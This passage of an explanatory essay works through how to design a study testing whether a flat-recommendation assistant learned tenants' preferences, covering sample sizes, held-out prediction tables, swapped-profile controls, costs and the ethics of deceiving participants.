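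If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points instead, *d* would fall to 0.13 and each side would need about 880 people. Detecting the effect of asking, at *d* = 0.9, would need only about 20 people on each side, so a small study could easily detect the benefit of feeling heard and miss the benefit of fit.

The design can also show whether asking questions makes people more or less sensitive to fit. Tenants who have just said that they want quiet may be quicker to notice a list of noisy flats, or pleasant questions may make them more forgiving of one. In the invented results, the effect of fit is 0.2 in both rows, so asking makes no difference to it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects in the two rows would take about 3,100 people, four times as many as detecting the average effect of fit.

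### Which results would support the claim

The satisfaction scores alone cannot show whether the assistant learned the tenants' objectives. An effect of only 0.2 could mean that the assistant learned well but tenants hardly noticed, or that it learned badly and their own profiles were little better than a stranger's. The held-out choices distinguish these cases. The computer can test both kinds of profile on everyone, whatever list they saw. The table gives invented rates of correct prediction for two possible versions of the assistant:

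| Held-out pairs | Another tenant's profile | Own profile, weights right | Own profile, quiet and light reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Quiet and dark against bright and noisy | 50% | 80% | 20% |

If tenants repeat their own choices 90 per cent of the time, the version with the right weights performs close to the best anyone could expect. Its results would support the claim that it learned the objective, at least for flats like these, even though the satisfaction score barely responds to fit.

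The version with the weights reversed does just as well on ordinary pairs, and the tenant's own profile could still raise satisfaction by 0.2 because it has the commute right. But the reversed version predicts the difficult pairs less accurately than a coin toss, which refutes the claim that it learned how tenants weigh quiet against light.

Other combinations are possible:

| Own profile predicts choices better? | Own profile gets higher satisfaction? | Most likely explanation |
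|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The assistant learned something personal, and the score responds to it |
| Yes | No | The assistant learned something personal, but the score does not show it |
| No | No | The assistant learned little, or the profiles were too similar |
| No | Yes | Participants found out their group, or the choices left out something they cared about |

A "no" counts as evidence only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Two clear "yes" answers show that the assistant learned something about each tenant, but not that it learned everything important. Whether it did depends on how close the accuracy of its predictions comes to the tenants' own consistency, particularly on the difficult pairs.

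### Cost, consent and similar tenants

A study of this size is expensive for a small company, though perhaps less than it sounds. Eder and colleagues paid participants an average of $9.66 an hour. At that rate, an hour from each of 785 people would cost about $7,600, plus the cost of building the sham. The company could save money by showing each person two lists in random order, one based on their own profile and one on a stranger's. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.5, about 196 people would be enough to detect the same effect of fit. But people who see both lists may guess the study's purpose, and their second rating will depend partly on the first.

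The more serious objection is that the study misleads people. Participants are told that the recommendations are personal when half of them are not, and they describe their wishes to an assistant that doesn't use them. Eder and colleagues left the chatbot's assigned opinion and personality out of their initial description, chose topics with low stakes, then explained everything and let people withdraw. The housing study could do the same, and also make sure that nobody signs a lease based on a stranger's profile. Every participant should see the flats chosen for them before leaving. Participants would also have to agree to let others see recommendations based on their answers, but never the answers themselves.

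Researchers could avoid most of the deception by telling all participants that the list may come from their own profile or from another person's. Drug trials similarly tell patients that they may receive a placebo. Expectations would be lower than in a real product, but they would be the same in every group.

Finally, the swapped profiles may be too similar. Most tenants dislike noise, so a stranger's profile may produce nearly the same list. If fit raises satisfaction by 0.5 points but 60 per cent of the swaps make no difference to the list, the measured effect will average only 0.2 points.

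Tests on language models show how much the choice of stranger can matter. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of a user's past behaviour and measured how much the records helped it predict what that user would write or choose. The user's own records raised the log-likelihood by 0.041 per token (a word or part of a word), similar records from other users by 0.024, and a completely swapped profile by 0.005. A well-matched stranger's records could thus provide more than half the benefit of the user's own. On a general index of output quality, where the user's own profile scored 100, even the complete swap scored 98.0, so researchers using only that index might have concluded that profiles hardly mattered. *From Preference Data to Personalization* includes matched, mismatched and no-identity conditions, which helps to separate the effect of having any profile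 from the effect of having the right one.

Researchers can measure the similarity before they collect any ratings. *Activity or connectivity?*, a neurofeedback study of people with Huntington's disease, checked that each control participant's own brain signal had very little correlation with the borrowed one. The housing study could compare each tenant's list with the stranger's and pair people whose lists differ. It should also vary how much the lists differ. If the score responds to fit, satisfaction should fall as the stranger's list gets further from the tenant's own.

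Choosing only very different strangers would make personalisation look more valuable than it is, since no company would otherwise offer someone who wants quiet the flats meant for someone who wants to live above a bar. A fifth group, given a list of generally popular flats, would show more fairly what the assistant adds. If that group is just as satisfied and the popular list predicts the held-out choices just as well, the assistant may have learned what tenants want in general but little about each one.
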